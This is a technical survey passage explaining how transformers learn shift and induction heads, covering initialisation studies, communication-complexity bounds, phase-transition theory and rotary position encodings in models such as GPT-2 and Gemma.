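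$$s_{\text{pos}} = \sum_{\text{swaps}} \alpha \cos(w', w), \qquad s_{\text{sym}} = \sum_{\text{swaps}} \alpha \cos(w', \bar w) ,$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The factors $\alpha$ add up to one and favour swaps between positions with very different weights.

Suppose a head gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two positions, and the tokens at those positions are swapped. If the weights stay at the same positions, this swap contributes a cosine of 1 to the positional score and 0.22 to the symbolic score. If the weights move with the tokens, the two values are reversed. A head with uniform attention gets 1 on both, so both scores start high in an untrained model. Urrutia and colleagues therefore count a head as "pure" only when one score is high and the other low.

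The models reached their best accuracy only once their heads had become purely positional or purely symbolic. The letter task needed only symbolic heads, while the number task needed positional heads to make the hops and symbolic heads to keep the answer at the last position through the remaining layers. In the number task, the model learned one-hop inputs first and longer paths later, as more positional heads formed, whereas in the letter task it learned all path lengths at almost the same time.

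In the number task, the answer moves forward through the text layer by layer. In the small example, position four would first collect the f from position one. Position five could then collect it from position four, and position seven from position five. Urrutia and colleagues saw this in their trained model. The last position attended to the right place in earlier layers but received nothing until the letter arrived there.

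This operation is not a fixed shift. In the table above, the four numbers lead back by 3, 1, 2 and 2 places, so the attention pattern has no stripe parallel to the diagonal, and other numbers would produce a different pattern. The head still counts as positional because the score measures whether attention depends on the contents of the earlier positions, and the swaps rearrange only those earlier tokens, not the query token. To test whether a positional head is also a shift head, one would have to change the query token and check that the distance stays the same. The two-anchor model of Zhang and colleagues would pass this test, since it handled its two distances with two separate heads whose patterns never changed.

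RoPE can support both operations. Urrutia and colleagues constructed a head in which every key starts as the same unit vector, and RoPE turns it by an angle $\theta$ per position. The query for the number $m$ starts out turned back by $m\theta$. For a query at position $n$, the score of position $j$ is then

$$s_{nj} = \cos\big((n - j - m)\,\theta\big),$$

which is largest at $j = n - m$. With $m = 1$ for every token, the same formula gives a previous-token head. The queries and keys of one layer in the trained model had a similar arrangement.

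The construction should also work less well on longer inputs. It represents every distance as an angle on the same circle, so as the text grows, some wrong distance ends up at almost the same angle as the right one. Urrutia and colleagues proved that for an input of $n$ tokens, the gap between the best and second-best scores cannot exceed $2\pi^2/n^2$, which is 0.07 for 17 tokens and 0.002 for 100. In their construction for the letter task, the directions of the vectors encode letters, and a slow rotation changes them only slightly. With eight letters and a rotation speed taken from the trained model, the corresponding limit on the gap at 100 tokens is still 0.13.

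The prediction was tested by adding irrelevant tokens at the start of the input, which left the correct path unchanged. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy on inputs up to a length of 850, about fifty times its training length. The number model barely worked on longer inputs. Several commercial language models, including GPT 5.5, also did better on a one-hop letter task than on a one-hop number task.

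The theory explains only part of the experimental result. The formula covers a head with a single rotation speed and vectors of fixed length, while a trained head can combine many speeds and use longer vectors. An upper limit on the gap can predict failure in the number task, but it cannot guarantee success in the letter task. All the models trained for the study used RoPE, so the evidence that the position encoding causes the difference comes from the construction, not from comparing encodings.

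### The same data with different initial weights

The tasks above differ in their data. The composite-anchor studies keep the data and architecture the same and vary the size of the random weights with which training begins. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, a key item $x$ comes just before two anchors, each with its own operation:

$$1: x+5, \qquad 2: x+1, \qquad 3: x-2, \qquad 4: x-8 .$$

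The sequence 23, 1, 2 therefore gives 29, and six irrelevant numbers fill the rest of the input. In training, 14 of the 16 possible anchor pairs follow this rule. The pair (3, 4) is an exception, with the answer $x - 6$ instead of the $x - 10$ that the rule would give. The pair (4, 3) never appears in training. When a trained model is tested on it, the answer $x - 10$ indicates that the model has learned the separate operations and combines them, while $x - 6$ indicates that it treats (4, 3) as the same unit as (3, 4).

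The researchers drew each layer's initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $d^{-\gamma}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs to the layer. For $d = 400$, that is 0.05 when $\gamma = 0.5$ and about 0.008 when $\gamma = 0.8$. Small initial weights led to the answer $x - 10$ and larger ones to $x - 6$. With still larger weights, deep models failed even on familiar pairs. Each accuracy is the best of nine learning rates, chosen separately for each of the two answers and averaged over three random seeds. The comparison therefore shows the accuracy a setting can reach, which may differ from that of a typical run.

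The two kinds of model also move information differently. For two-layer models with one head per layer, the researchers traced these routes:

| | $\gamma = 0.5$ (larger weights) | $\gamma = 0.8$ (smaller weights) |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Both anchors go to the last position | The key item goes to each anchor's position |
| Second layer | The key item goes to the last position | Both anchor positions go to the last position |
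| Answer for (4, 3) | $x - 6$ | $x - 10$ |

The right-hand column resembles the identity task, where the first layer brings the anchor and key item together and the second layer fetches the result. But in the right-hand column, the same first-layer head has to attend one place back from the first anchor and two places back from the second, so the layer does not perform one fixed shift.

Small initial weights do not always lead to this route. In *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025) trained a two-layer, one-head model on a related task. Ten of the task's anchors add their own value to the key item. For ten others, each combination of key item and anchors has a random answer that the model can only memorise. With $\gamma = 0.3$, the model learned both kinds at almost the same rate and did not generalise to unseen pairs of adding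 anchors. With $\gamma = 0.8$, it learned to add much sooner than it learned the random answers, and it generalised to unseen pairs.

In its first layer, however, each position gave nearly equal weight to itself and every earlier position, so the $i$-th row of the attention pattern contained weights close to $1/i$. The layer neither shifted nor sent the key item to the anchors. Yao and colleagues proved that attention starts out this way when the initial weights are small enough, because all the scores are then close to zero. In their task the pattern could stay that way through training, because averaging loses the order of the anchors but the order doesn't affect their sum. A second layer then located the key item using position vectors.

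The order of the anchors also makes the 2024 experiment harder to interpret. Adding 5 and then 1 gives the same result as adding 1 and then 5, so every training pair that appears in both orders has the same answer in both. A model that answers $x - 6$ for (4, 3) has extended a real pattern in the data, so it is a little unfair to call this memorisation. The researchers note that (4, 3) has no natural correct answer.

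Their follow-up, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, avoids the problem by leaving both (3, 4) and (4, 3) out of training, so the training data contains no exception to the rule. With the largest initial weights, the model did poorly even on new examples of pairs it had seen in training. With mid-sized weights, it handled those examples but failed on the two unseen pairs. It succeeded on both the seen and unseen pairs only with the smallest weights. This is better evidence that initialisation affects whether a model learns the separate operations.

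Smaller initial weights are not always better. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) replaced addition with eight random rearrangements of 16 symbols, where the order of application generally matters. The model trained on 45 of the 64 pairs of rearrangements and was tested on the other 19. All 12 runs with the larger of two initialisations reached at least 84% accuracy on the unseen pairs, while only 8 of 12 with the smaller one exceeded 50%. Ali uses $\gamma$ for the scale itself, so a larger $\gamma$ means larger weights. In the notation of the earlier papers, the larger initialisation corresponds to $\gamma \approx 0.48$ and the smaller one to $\gamma \approx 0.67$. The better scale here was therefore close to the one that produced $x - 6$ in the 2024 experiment.

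Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, was just as important. Without it, accuracy on unseen pairs stayed below 20% at every initial scale. Applying weight decay only during the first quarter of training left accuracy at 15%, but applying it only for an equally long period in the middle could bring accuracy to about 90%, the same as applying it throughout.

Two models trained with the same settings can learn different operations. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) examines two-layer models on tasks that one attention layer can solve. Depending on the random initial weights, some models used the second layer and others did not. Both solutions were exact on inputs like those in training, but they differed in how well they worked on longer ones. Changing the relative scale of the two layers' initial weights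 made one solution or the other more likely.

Most of the anchor experiments also compute the loss only on the last output, unlike ordinary language model training. In *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training*, Lin, Zhang and Xu (2025) returned to the task with the exception for (3, 4) and trained GPT-2 models to predict every token, including the random filler. At a standard initial scale, models trained only on the last token favoured $x - 6$. Training on every token changed the preference to $x - 10$, and the effect was stronger in deeper models. Lin and colleagues suggest that the unpredictable tokens act as noise that discourages memorisation. If so, an initial scale that leads to memorisation in a toy model need not do so in a language model, which trains on every token.

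## Mathematical accounts of how a shift head is learned

In the toy models described so far, one layer had to shift tokens before another could find the answer. Theoretical work explains why the shift usually requires an earlier layer and under what conditions training produces it.

### Why one layer is not enough

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes et al., 2023) compared one-layer and two-layer models on artificial text with letter frequencies like Shakespeare's. Within each sequence, each of a few trigger letters was always followed by the same letter, but that letter changed from one sequence to the next, so a model could predict it reliably only by looking back to an earlier occurrence of the trigger. With a fixed set of triggers, a two-layer model with one head per layer got more than 99% of these predictions right, while a one-layer model got about 55%.

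A failure in training does not show that a task is impossible. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved a limit that holds for any choice of weights. Suppose a one-layer transformer has $h$ heads, vectors with $m$ entries and $p$ bits for each number. If it performs induction correctly on every input of $n$ tokens, then

$$h\,m\,p \ge c\,n$$

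for some fixed $c > 0$. A two-layer transformer can do the same task with $h$ and $m$ fixed and $p$ growing only as fast as $\log n$.

The proof uses a game from the theory of communication. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice may send Bob a single message, but she doesn't know which bit he wants, so her message must contain at least $k$ bits. If a small one-layer transformer could perform induction, the two of them could use it to get by with a shorter message. They write a sequence together, in which Alice supplies her bits and Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and zeros before the others. Here Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third:

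| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied by | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | both |
| Token | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ? | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? |

The last token is a question mark, and the token after the previous question mark is 1, so induction gives Bob his answer. To run the transformer, Bob needs the output of each head at position nine. That output is a weighted average over all positions, and in a one-layer model each key and value depends only on the token at its own position. The average therefore has the form

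$$\frac{A + B}{Z_A + Z_B},$$

where $A$ and $Z_A$ involve only Alice's tokens and Bob can compute $B$ and $Z_B$ himself. Alice sends $A/Z_A$ and $\log Z_A$, which is $m + 1$ numbers for each head. Her whole message then has a length proportional to $hmp$, and since it must contain at least $k = (n-1)/2$ bits, $hmp$ has to grow with $n$.

This argument would fail if an earlier layer shifted tokens, because position six would then hold Bob's question mark as well as Alice's 1, and Alice could no longer compute her part of the sum alone. It fails for the same reason if a single layer's keys and values already include those of the previous position. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) proved that one such layer can perform induction.

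The bound barely constrains models on short texts. With 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, the product $hmp$ is about 147,000, far more than the 256 tokens in Bietti and colleagues' sequences. The 55% accuracy is probably due to difficulty in training rather than this theorem. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes the result as showing that a one-layer transformer cannot perform induction if its size does not grow with the length of the input. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points out that bounds of this type do not rule out a given number of heads succeeding with a large enough dimension or high enough precision.

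### How much data it takes to learn a shift

Lavie and colleagues studied when training produces a shift, which the impossibility proof does not predict. Their task consists only of the shift. Each sequence has $L$ tokens, drawn independently from a vocabulary of $V$, and the correct output at every position is the previous token. The model has one layer and one head. In the main experiments, they set $L = 25$ and $V = 5$ and varied the number of training sequences, $P$.

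Their theory is Bayesian. It starts from random weights, which make some attention patterns more probable than others, and then works out how the training data change those probabilities. In general an attention matrix for 25 positions has 625 entries, but the theory needs only two numbers:

$$G = \hat c_1\,\frac{J}{L} + \hat c_G\,\frac{S}{\sqrt{L}} .$$

Here $J$ is a matrix of ones, which represents uniform attention, and $S$ is the exact shift. Because the tokens are random, all wrong positions are equivalent and can share the same weight. Lavie and colleagues call $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_G$ order parameters, a term from physics for the few numbers that describe the state of a large system. In their trained softmax models, $J$ and $S$ together accounted for practically all of the attention.

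Softmax makes each row of $G$ sum to one, so a single number determines $G$. If $s$ is the share of the exact shift, then $G = (1-s)\,J/L + s\,S$. For four positions and $s = 0.6$, every position attends to its predecessor with weight 0.7 and to each of the other three positions, including itself, with weight 0.1.

Such a pattern requires a gap $\delta$ between the score of the correct position and the other scores. In the theory, random weights make large gaps improbable, with a penalty that grows as $\delta^2$. The benefit of better predictions counteracts this penalty and grows with $P$. The table shows the balance between the two for 25 positions, calculated from the formula of Lavie and colleagues. The calculation uses a weight scale of 1 and a noise scale of 1.2, which also reproduce the thresholds they give for linear attention. A higher balance means a more probable pattern.

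| Score gap $\delta$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the previous token | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Cost, $\delta^2$ | 0.25 | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| Benefit minus cost, $P = 250$ | 0.19 | 0.06 | −0.09 |
| Benefit minus cost, $P = 280$ | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

With 250 sequences, the nearly uniform pattern in the first column is the best of the three. With 280, the pattern in the last column is the best and the middle one is the worst. The weight in the most probable pattern therefore jumps from about 0.06 to almost 0.2 without taking the values in between. The theory multiplies these balances by a large factor before turning them into probabilities, so even a small difference in balance makes one pattern much more probable than another.

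With these numbers, the switch comes at roughly 270 sequences. In the trained models, the loss dropped abruptly at about 300, but the shift was not yet fully learned. The stripe below the diagonal was only starting to appear in the attention pattern then, and it was sharp by 800.

Physicists call a jump of this kind a first-order phase transition. Two states are each stable against small changes, and at some threshold the better one ceases to be the better one. In a second-order transition, the order parameter instead grows continuously from zero. The standard example is a system that settles at the lowest point of

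$$F(m) = \frac{r}{2}m^2 + \frac{u}{4}m^4, \qquad u > 0 .$$

When $r$ is positive, the curve's lowest point is at $m = 0$. When $r$ is negative, the curve has two lowest points, at $m = \pm\sqrt{-r/u}$. With $u = 1$, these are at $m = \pm 0.1$ for $r = -0.01$ and $m = \pm 0.2$ for $r = -0.04$. Near the threshold at $r = 0$, the curve is almost flat around zero, so $m$ fluctuates widely, which can warn of the transition. Strictly, both kinds of transition exist only in infinitely large systems, and finite models smooth them out.

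Lavie and colleagues found a second-order transition when they replaced softmax with linear attention, which uses the scores themselves, divided by $L$, as weights. These weights need not sum to one, so they can all start at zero. As $P$ grows, uniform attention appears first and increases continuously from zero. It gives the model the token frequencies in the sequence, which help a little in guessing the previous token. In the theory, this transition occurs at about 23 sequences, but the description of the experiments gives about 100. The shift then starts to replace uniform attention at about 320 sequences in the theory. This change is a crossover, meaning that it is fast but smooth. A softmax head does not need the earlier stage because equal scores already give it uniform attention.

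The theory also predicts that, for long sequences, the softmax threshold grows with sequence length $L$ roughly as $L \ln^2 L$ and the linear crossover as $L^{3/2}V^{1/2}$, so softmax should eventually need less data. At 25 tokens, the two thresholds are almost the same.

### What the theory leaves out

This theory explains how a model learns a shift when the training labels directly require one. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so a shift in an early layer helps only if a later part of the model uses it. The tokens in the task are also independent, unlike the words of a real text. Without a causal mask, every position chooses among the same 25 candidates, but in a language model the second position has two candidates and the thousandth has a thousand. The derivation also assumes extremely wide vectors (the experiments used 10,000 dimensions) and strong regularisation,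 which penalises large weights. Lavie and colleagues name a two-layer model with a causal mask as the natural next step.

They also argue that a first-order transition would make a new capability hard to anticipate, since the order parameter need not change much before the jump. They connect this with the abrupt appearance of induction heads in language model training. But the jump in their theory occurs as $P$ increases, with a new model trained to completion for each value of $P$, whereas the changes in language models occur during a single run. A jump across values of $P$ does not imply a jump during training, so their argument is plausible but not yet established for real training.

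Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, followed training over time in a simplified two-layer model. Each input lists $N$ items with their labels and ends by repeating one of the items, whose label the model must give. The researchers proved that if all weights start at zero and the data have enough symmetry, training changes only 19 independent quantities, however large the model is. In their experiments, just three of these did the work:

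- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it, which is the shift.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label whose stored item matches it.
- $\gamma$ sends the retrieved label to the output.

They then proved, for a version with only these three quantities, that $\gamma$ emerges first, $\beta$ second and $\alpha$ last. Before the attention patterns form, the average over the context already includes the right label, so the output weights have something to learn from. Once the output weights work, the matching head can improve, because even the untrained first layer gives each label a faint trace of its item. The first layer gets a strong training signal to attend to the right place only after the matching head improves, and $\alpha$ then rises quickly. The shift is therefore the last part to form, although it is the first step when the trained model runs.

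Bietti and colleagues found the same order, from output to input. They proved that three gradient steps are enough in a simplified setting, first for the output matrix, then for the matching head and then for the previous-token head. This order also fits Gonon and colleagues' finding that the previous-token and induction scores rise together. If the matching head is only partly formed until the shift sharpens, both scores can rise during the same drop in the loss.

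In the analysis by Muşat and colleagues, the total learning time grows as $N^2$, so doubling the context length roughly quadruples it. Lavie and colleagues note that a phase transition and a crossover can follow the same growth law, so such timescales cannot be used to tell them apart. The two theories thus address different questions, and neither covers an ordinary language model, in which many tasks compete for the same early heads.

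### Why absolute positions make late shifts hard to learn

A learned shift may not work equally well throughout a text. In an absolute position encoding, each position $t$ has its own vector $p_t$. Bietti and colleagues described a perfect previous-token head for such a model with the matrix

$$W = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top .$$

If the position vectors are nearly orthogonal, multiplying this matrix by $p_t^\top$ on the left and $p_{t-1}$ on the right gives about 1, and any other pair of positions gives about 0. The matrix in effect stores each pair of adjacent positions separately, so learning to attend from position 20 to position 19 does not help the head attend from position 200 to position 199.

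In the training of Bietti and colleagues, the head learned the facts for the first 64 positions much faster than the later ones. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, restated the three-step result in a form that shows why. After training, the main term of the score that links position $t$ to position $t-1$ is proportional to

$$\frac{\pi_{t-1}}{t}\cdot\frac{t-1}{t},$$

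where $\pi_{t-1}$ is the probability that a trigger first appears at position $t-1$. (The formula leaves out a remainder that shrinks as the vocabulary grows.) The factor $1/t$ reflects the untrained head, which spreads its attention over all $t$ available positions and so receives only a weak signal about any one of them. The probability matters because the model needs to have linked a trigger to its successor only once, and the first opportunity usually comes early. If each token had a 2% chance of being the trigger, the main term would be more than 300 times smaller at position 200 than at position 20.

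A relative encoding has a vector for each distance instead. The vector $r_{-1}$ means "one place back" everywhere in the text, so examples from all positions train the same association. Wang and Sato proved that the resulting score contains a sum over all training positions and does not depend on where the head is reading. They then trained both kinds of model on 256-token sequences. In the relative model, more than 90% of the associations they tested were correct. The absolute model failed on most positions after 128. If a trigger first appears in the second half of a text, an absolute model can miss the pattern altogether.

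Even with constant scores, the shift weakens as the number of candidates grows, because the gap between the right position's score and the others stays fixed. In Wang and Sato's simplest construction, the gap is 1, so the right position gets a weight of only 0.03 among 100 candidates. Their stronger version corrects this by multiplying the scores by a large constant. The 90% figure does not measure this weakening, because they tested only whether the right distance scores highest.

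Their relative encoding also has a weakness. It links $r_{-1}$ to the embedding of each query token, so the head may not shift at a token that training did not cover. The absolute version avoids this problem because its score depends only on positions. D'Angelo and colleagues' construction avoids both problems by adding to the score a learned number that depends only on distance. Rotary position encoding also makes scores depend on distance, but by a different mechanism.

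### Several shifts feeding one matching head

A single previous-token head lets a later layer match on one token. That is often too little context, because what follows a word like "of" depends heavily on the word before it. D'Angelo and colleagues' construction uses $k$ shift heads so that the second layer can compare the last $k$ tokens with every earlier group of $k$ tokens. At a finite attention scale, the second layer's single matching head also gives some weight to partial matches.

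Take the text A B C A D E B F A B, with $k = 2$. The model has to predict what follows the final pair, A B. After the first layer, the position of C also holds B and A, the two tokens before it, and the same applies at every later position. The second layer compares these stored pairs with the final pair. Each matching token adds $\beta$ to the score, so after the exponential in the softmax, a full match counts $e^{2\beta}$, a partial match $e^{\beta}$ and no match 1. With $\beta = 2$:

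| Earlier pair | Token that followed | Matches with A B | Weight before normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B | C | both tokens | 54.6 |
| E B | F | recent token only | 7.4 |
| A D | E | older token only | 7.4 |
| the five other pairs | A, D, B, A, B | none | 1 each |

The weights add up to 74.4, so the head predicts C with a probability of 0.73, E and F with 0.10 each, and A, B and D with 0.07 in total. Raising $\beta$ to 5 would give C a probability of 0.99. With $\beta = 0$, the matches would have no effect, and the head would predict each token according to how often it occurs at the eight positions it compares.

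If the first token changes from A to G, there is no longer a full match. C, E and F each follow a partial match, so each gets a probability of 0.27. The model has fallen back on shorter contexts without an explicit rule for doing so. Count-based text predictors needed such a rule because most long word sequences never occur in the data. One classical method, Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, mixes predictions from contexts of different lengths in fixed proportions. In the transformer, the proportions depend on which matches the text contains, and a match on the older token alone also counts.

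A start token can provide another kind of smoothing by acting as an attention sink. If the matching head gives it a fixed share of attention and its value vector represents all tokens equally, every token receives a small amount of probability. This has the same effect as adding a constant to each count. If the head attends only to full matches and adds 1 for each of the six letters in the example, C gets a probability of $2/7$ and each of the other letters gets $1/7$.

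The construction proves only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, D'Angelo and colleagues generated sequences over five tokens in which the last two tokens determined the probabilities of the next one. These probabilities differed between sequences, so the model had to infer them from the sequence itself. They trained simplified transformers and a standard two-layer transformer with feed-forward parts and normalisation. In both, one first-layer head learned to shift by one place and another by two, and the second layer spread its attention over full and partial matches.

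On data in which pairs ending in the same token tended to have similar successors, the transformers gave more weight to a match on the recent token than to one on the older token. If a match on the recent token added 3 to the score and a match on the older token added 1, the probability of F in the first example would rise to 0.24 and that of E would fall to 0.03. A hand-built model with two trainable numbers, one for each match, predicted as well on these data as the fully trained transformers.

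Like the two-anchor model of Zhang and colleagues, these transformers learned a two-place shift because it was useful for their training data. The rule that generated the sequences always depended on exactly the last two tokens, and the standard model had a separate learned number for each distance, which makes fixed shifts easy to represent. In ordinary text the useful distance varies, and an early layer has too few heads to use a separate one for every distance. A language model therefore probably uses shift heads for only the nearest few tokens, if it uses this arrangement at all.

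## How position encodings make a shift head possible

A previous-token head needs position information to pick out the previous token, and models provide it in different ways. GPT-2 small adds a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions to the token embeddings. Many newer models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead, which leads to rather different shift heads.

### Learned position vectors in GPT-2 small

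With learned position vectors, the obvious design is the matrix of Bietti and colleagues, which links each position to the one before it, but a forum study found little sign of this in GPT-2 small's previous-token heads. The model's position vectors form a helix when plotted along their three main directions, so neighbouring positions have very similar vectors. When the study gave each group of ten consecutive positions the same averaged vector, the main previous-token heads kept nearly the same attention patterns, and the model still copied the right word from earlier in a prompt. Its performance began to break down only with groups of 50 or 100.

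The heads must therefore get the exact order from somewhere else, and the causal mask can supply it. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that attention without a position encoding can take token order into account if it has a causal mask, but not if it has no mask. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly averages 20 tokens at position 20 and 21 at position 21, which gives later layers a way to tell the two positions apart. In the forum study, stopping every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers left the position vectors intact but disrupted the pattern of the strongest previous-token head, head 11 in layer 4 (counting from zero).

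To see what position information reaches the later layers, the study fed the model a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtracted the average vector. What remained was another helix, in almost the same three dimensions as the first but with different vectors. The early previous-token heads use this helix in an unexpected way. Picture the positions on a circle, with position $j$ at the angle $\omega j$. A query at position $i$ could point straight at position $i$ on the circle, or it could point along the circle at that place, in the direction of later positions. The scores would be

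$$\text{pointing at } i: \cos\big(\omega(j-i)\big), \qquad \text{pointing along the circle}: \sin\big(\omega(j-i)\big).$$

A cosine is nearly flat at its peak, so with $\omega = 0.01$ the first method separates the scores of neighbouring positions by only 0.00005. The second method separates them by 0.01, which is 200 times as much. GPT-2 small's early previous-token heads use the second method. It gives higher scores to later positions, but the causal mask removes all the future ones. The current token would then have the highest score, but these heads also give low scores to tokens that match the current one, so the previous token scores highest instead.

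Suppose the scores rise by 1 per position. In a long text, the current token would then get a weight of 0.63. If the head subtracts 3 from the current token's score, the previous token gets 0.58 and the rest goes mostly to the tokens just before it. This blurry shift works less well when the same word occurs twice in a row, because the head lowers the score of the previous token along with that of the current one.

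Head 11 in layer 4 is much sharper than the earlier heads. Its raw scores peak at distance one, whereas theirs dip at distance zero. Averaging the position information in groups of ten just before layer 2 badly damaged an early head, but doing the same just before layer 4 barely affected head 11. The forum study concluded that head 11 combines signals from at least six earlier, less precise heads. If so, GPT-2 small builds its best shift over several layers, unlike the toy model of Zhang and colleagues, where a single head does it. The evidence comes from a few heads and prompts in one small model, so other models with learned position vectors may build the shift differently.

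*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this account. It splits each attention score in GPT-2's first layer into six terms, two of which depend on the position vectors but not on which tokens are compared. One of these rises steadily with the position of the key. The other rises and falls like a wave but also favours nearby keys. Together with the mask, they should concentrate attention on the last few tokens. On real text, this prediction was close for head 7 at position 500 but failed for head 1, which mostly attends to the current token because it gives high scores to identical tokens. The two terms therefore make scores increase towards the current position, which produces a preference for nearby tokens but not an exact shift.

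### How rotation favours one distance

A head in the first layer has no output from earlier heads to use, so without a position encoding it cannot shift reliably. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* Their example is a start token followed by the same word twice. Both copies have the same key, so the second copy gives itself and its predecessor equal weight, and neither weight can exceed one half.

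RoPE gives the two copies different keys. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. Every plane has a fixed speed $g$, in radians per token. A query at position $i$ turns by $ig$ and a key at position $j$ by $jg$. Suppose that before these turns, the head's weights place the query an angle $\varphi$ behind the key. After the turns, the angle between them is $(i-j)g - \varphi$. With $\Delta = i - j$ for the distance and $A$ for the product of the two lengths, including the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, this plane adds

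$$s(\Delta) = A\cos(g\Delta - \varphi)$$

to the score. If $\varphi = g$, the score is highest at distance one, wherever in the text the two tokens are, an advantage that RoPE shares with Wang and Sato's relative encoding.

However, one plane is not enough. The table shows a plane that turns by one radian per token, a second that turns by half a radian, and their sum. Both planes have $A = 10$ and peak at distance one.

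| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10\cos(\Delta - 1)$ | 5.4 | 10 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| $10\cos(0.5(\Delta - 1))$ | 8.8 | 10 | 8.8 | −9.9 | 9.8 |
| Sum | 14.2 | 20 | 14.2 | −0.3 | 18.8 |

The first plane separates distance one from its neighbours, but distance seven is six radians further on, almost a full turn, so it scores nearly as high. If the head can attend to distances 0 to 9, the first plane alone gives the previous token a weight of 0.56 and the token at distance seven 0.38. Adding the second plane removes this false match and raises the previous token's weight to 0.99. If the range extends to distance 19, that weight falls to 0.68, because at distance fourteen both planes have nearly returned to their angles at distance one.

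A third plane at a quarter of a radian would remove the match at distance fourteen but leave one at distance 26, with a score of 29.9 against 30 at distance one. These speeds are especially prone to false matches because each is half the one before. The speeds in Gemma 7B, an open model Google released in 2024, are closer together, with each of its 128 planes turning about 7% slower than the one before. If the eight fastest planes all favour distance one equally, their contributions at distance seven almost exactly cancel.

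Slow planes avoid these early false matches but barely distinguish neighbouring tokens. The gap between distances one and two is $A(1 - \cos g)$, or roughly $Ag^2/2$ for small $g$. This gap is 4.6 for the plane at one radian per token, and a plane at a tenth of a radian would need $A \approx 920$ to match it. A sharp shift therefore needs several fast planes, unless the head has some other way to separate neighbours.

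Barbero and colleagues proved that a RoPE head can put as much weight as desired on the previous token in texts up to any fixed length. Their proof needs only one plane. No nonzero whole number of radians is exactly a whole number of turns, so the score is strictly highest at distance one, and a large enough $A$ gives the previous token nearly all the weight. But the required $A$ can be enormous, because scores at other distances can come very close to the highest. For example, 44 radians is very close to seven turns, so the first plane in the table scores 9.998 at distance 45, almost the same as at distance one.

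### Fast planes in language models

Barbero and colleagues then measured how Gemma 7B uses its planes. The fastest plane turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about one ten-thousandth of a radian. For each plane they measured the average length of the queries and keys, because a plane with short vectors can contribute little to the score. Across ten Shakespeare quotations, most heads relied mainly on the slow planes. In the first layer, heads 5 and 8 stood out for using the fast ones. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one.

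They also compared head 8's scores with the highest possible scores for vectors of the same lengths, which would require the query and key to line up in every plane. On seven tokens, the previous-token scores ranged from 14 to 35, while the current-token scores stayed between about −1 and 5. Head 8 therefore separates the previous token well from the current one, but it doesn't closely match the proof's construction, because its previous-token scores were only 18% to 45% of the maximum. The two heads that attend to the current token scored much closer to their maximum.

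Another Gemma head combines position with content. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start token. It uses fast planes to detect that the apostrophe is one place back, and a slow plane to favour the start token at any distance. A head that uses fast planes is therefore not necessarily a pure shift head.

*Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) examines Phi-1, a small Microsoft model in which RoPE rotates only half of each query and key. In the heads that use the fastest plane most strongly, the average query and key are about one radian apart in that plane. The plane turns by one radian per token, so its score peaks at a distance of one token, as in the derivation above.

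Jonasson also found a Phi-1 head that deals with distant false matches differently. It uses several planes to attend to the nearest few tokens, plus a very slow plane whose contribution starts at about −35. This slow plane turns less than half a circle over the model's whole 2,048-token context. Over the nearest 50 or so tokens, it lowers all scores by nearly the same amount, which barely changes the softmax output. The faster planes line up again at some larger distances, and the head would attend to tokens there if the slow plane didn't lower their scores more.

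For the shift to be the same in every text, the angles and lengths in these formulas must not vary much from token to token. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, checked this in Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. In the shift heads of these models, the queries of all tokens point in nearly the same direction before rotation, and so do the keys. They trace this to the token vectors, which lie roughly on a cone, and to query and key matrices that mostly keep the part along the cone's axis. What a token means then has little effect on the score, which becomes a sum of cosines of the distance:

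$$s(\Delta) \approx \sum_l A_l \cos(g_l \Delta - \varphi_l).$$

The shift patterns persisted on randomly generated prompts, as this formula would predict, and the fast and medium-speed planes contributed most to them. Cheng and colleagues found shifts of zero, one and two places, and some of more than 500. They proved that gradient descent produces shift heads in a shallow RoPE transformer if the token vectors lie on a cone and the plane speeds meet a further condition. These conditions are sufficient, but the proof does not establish that they are necessary.

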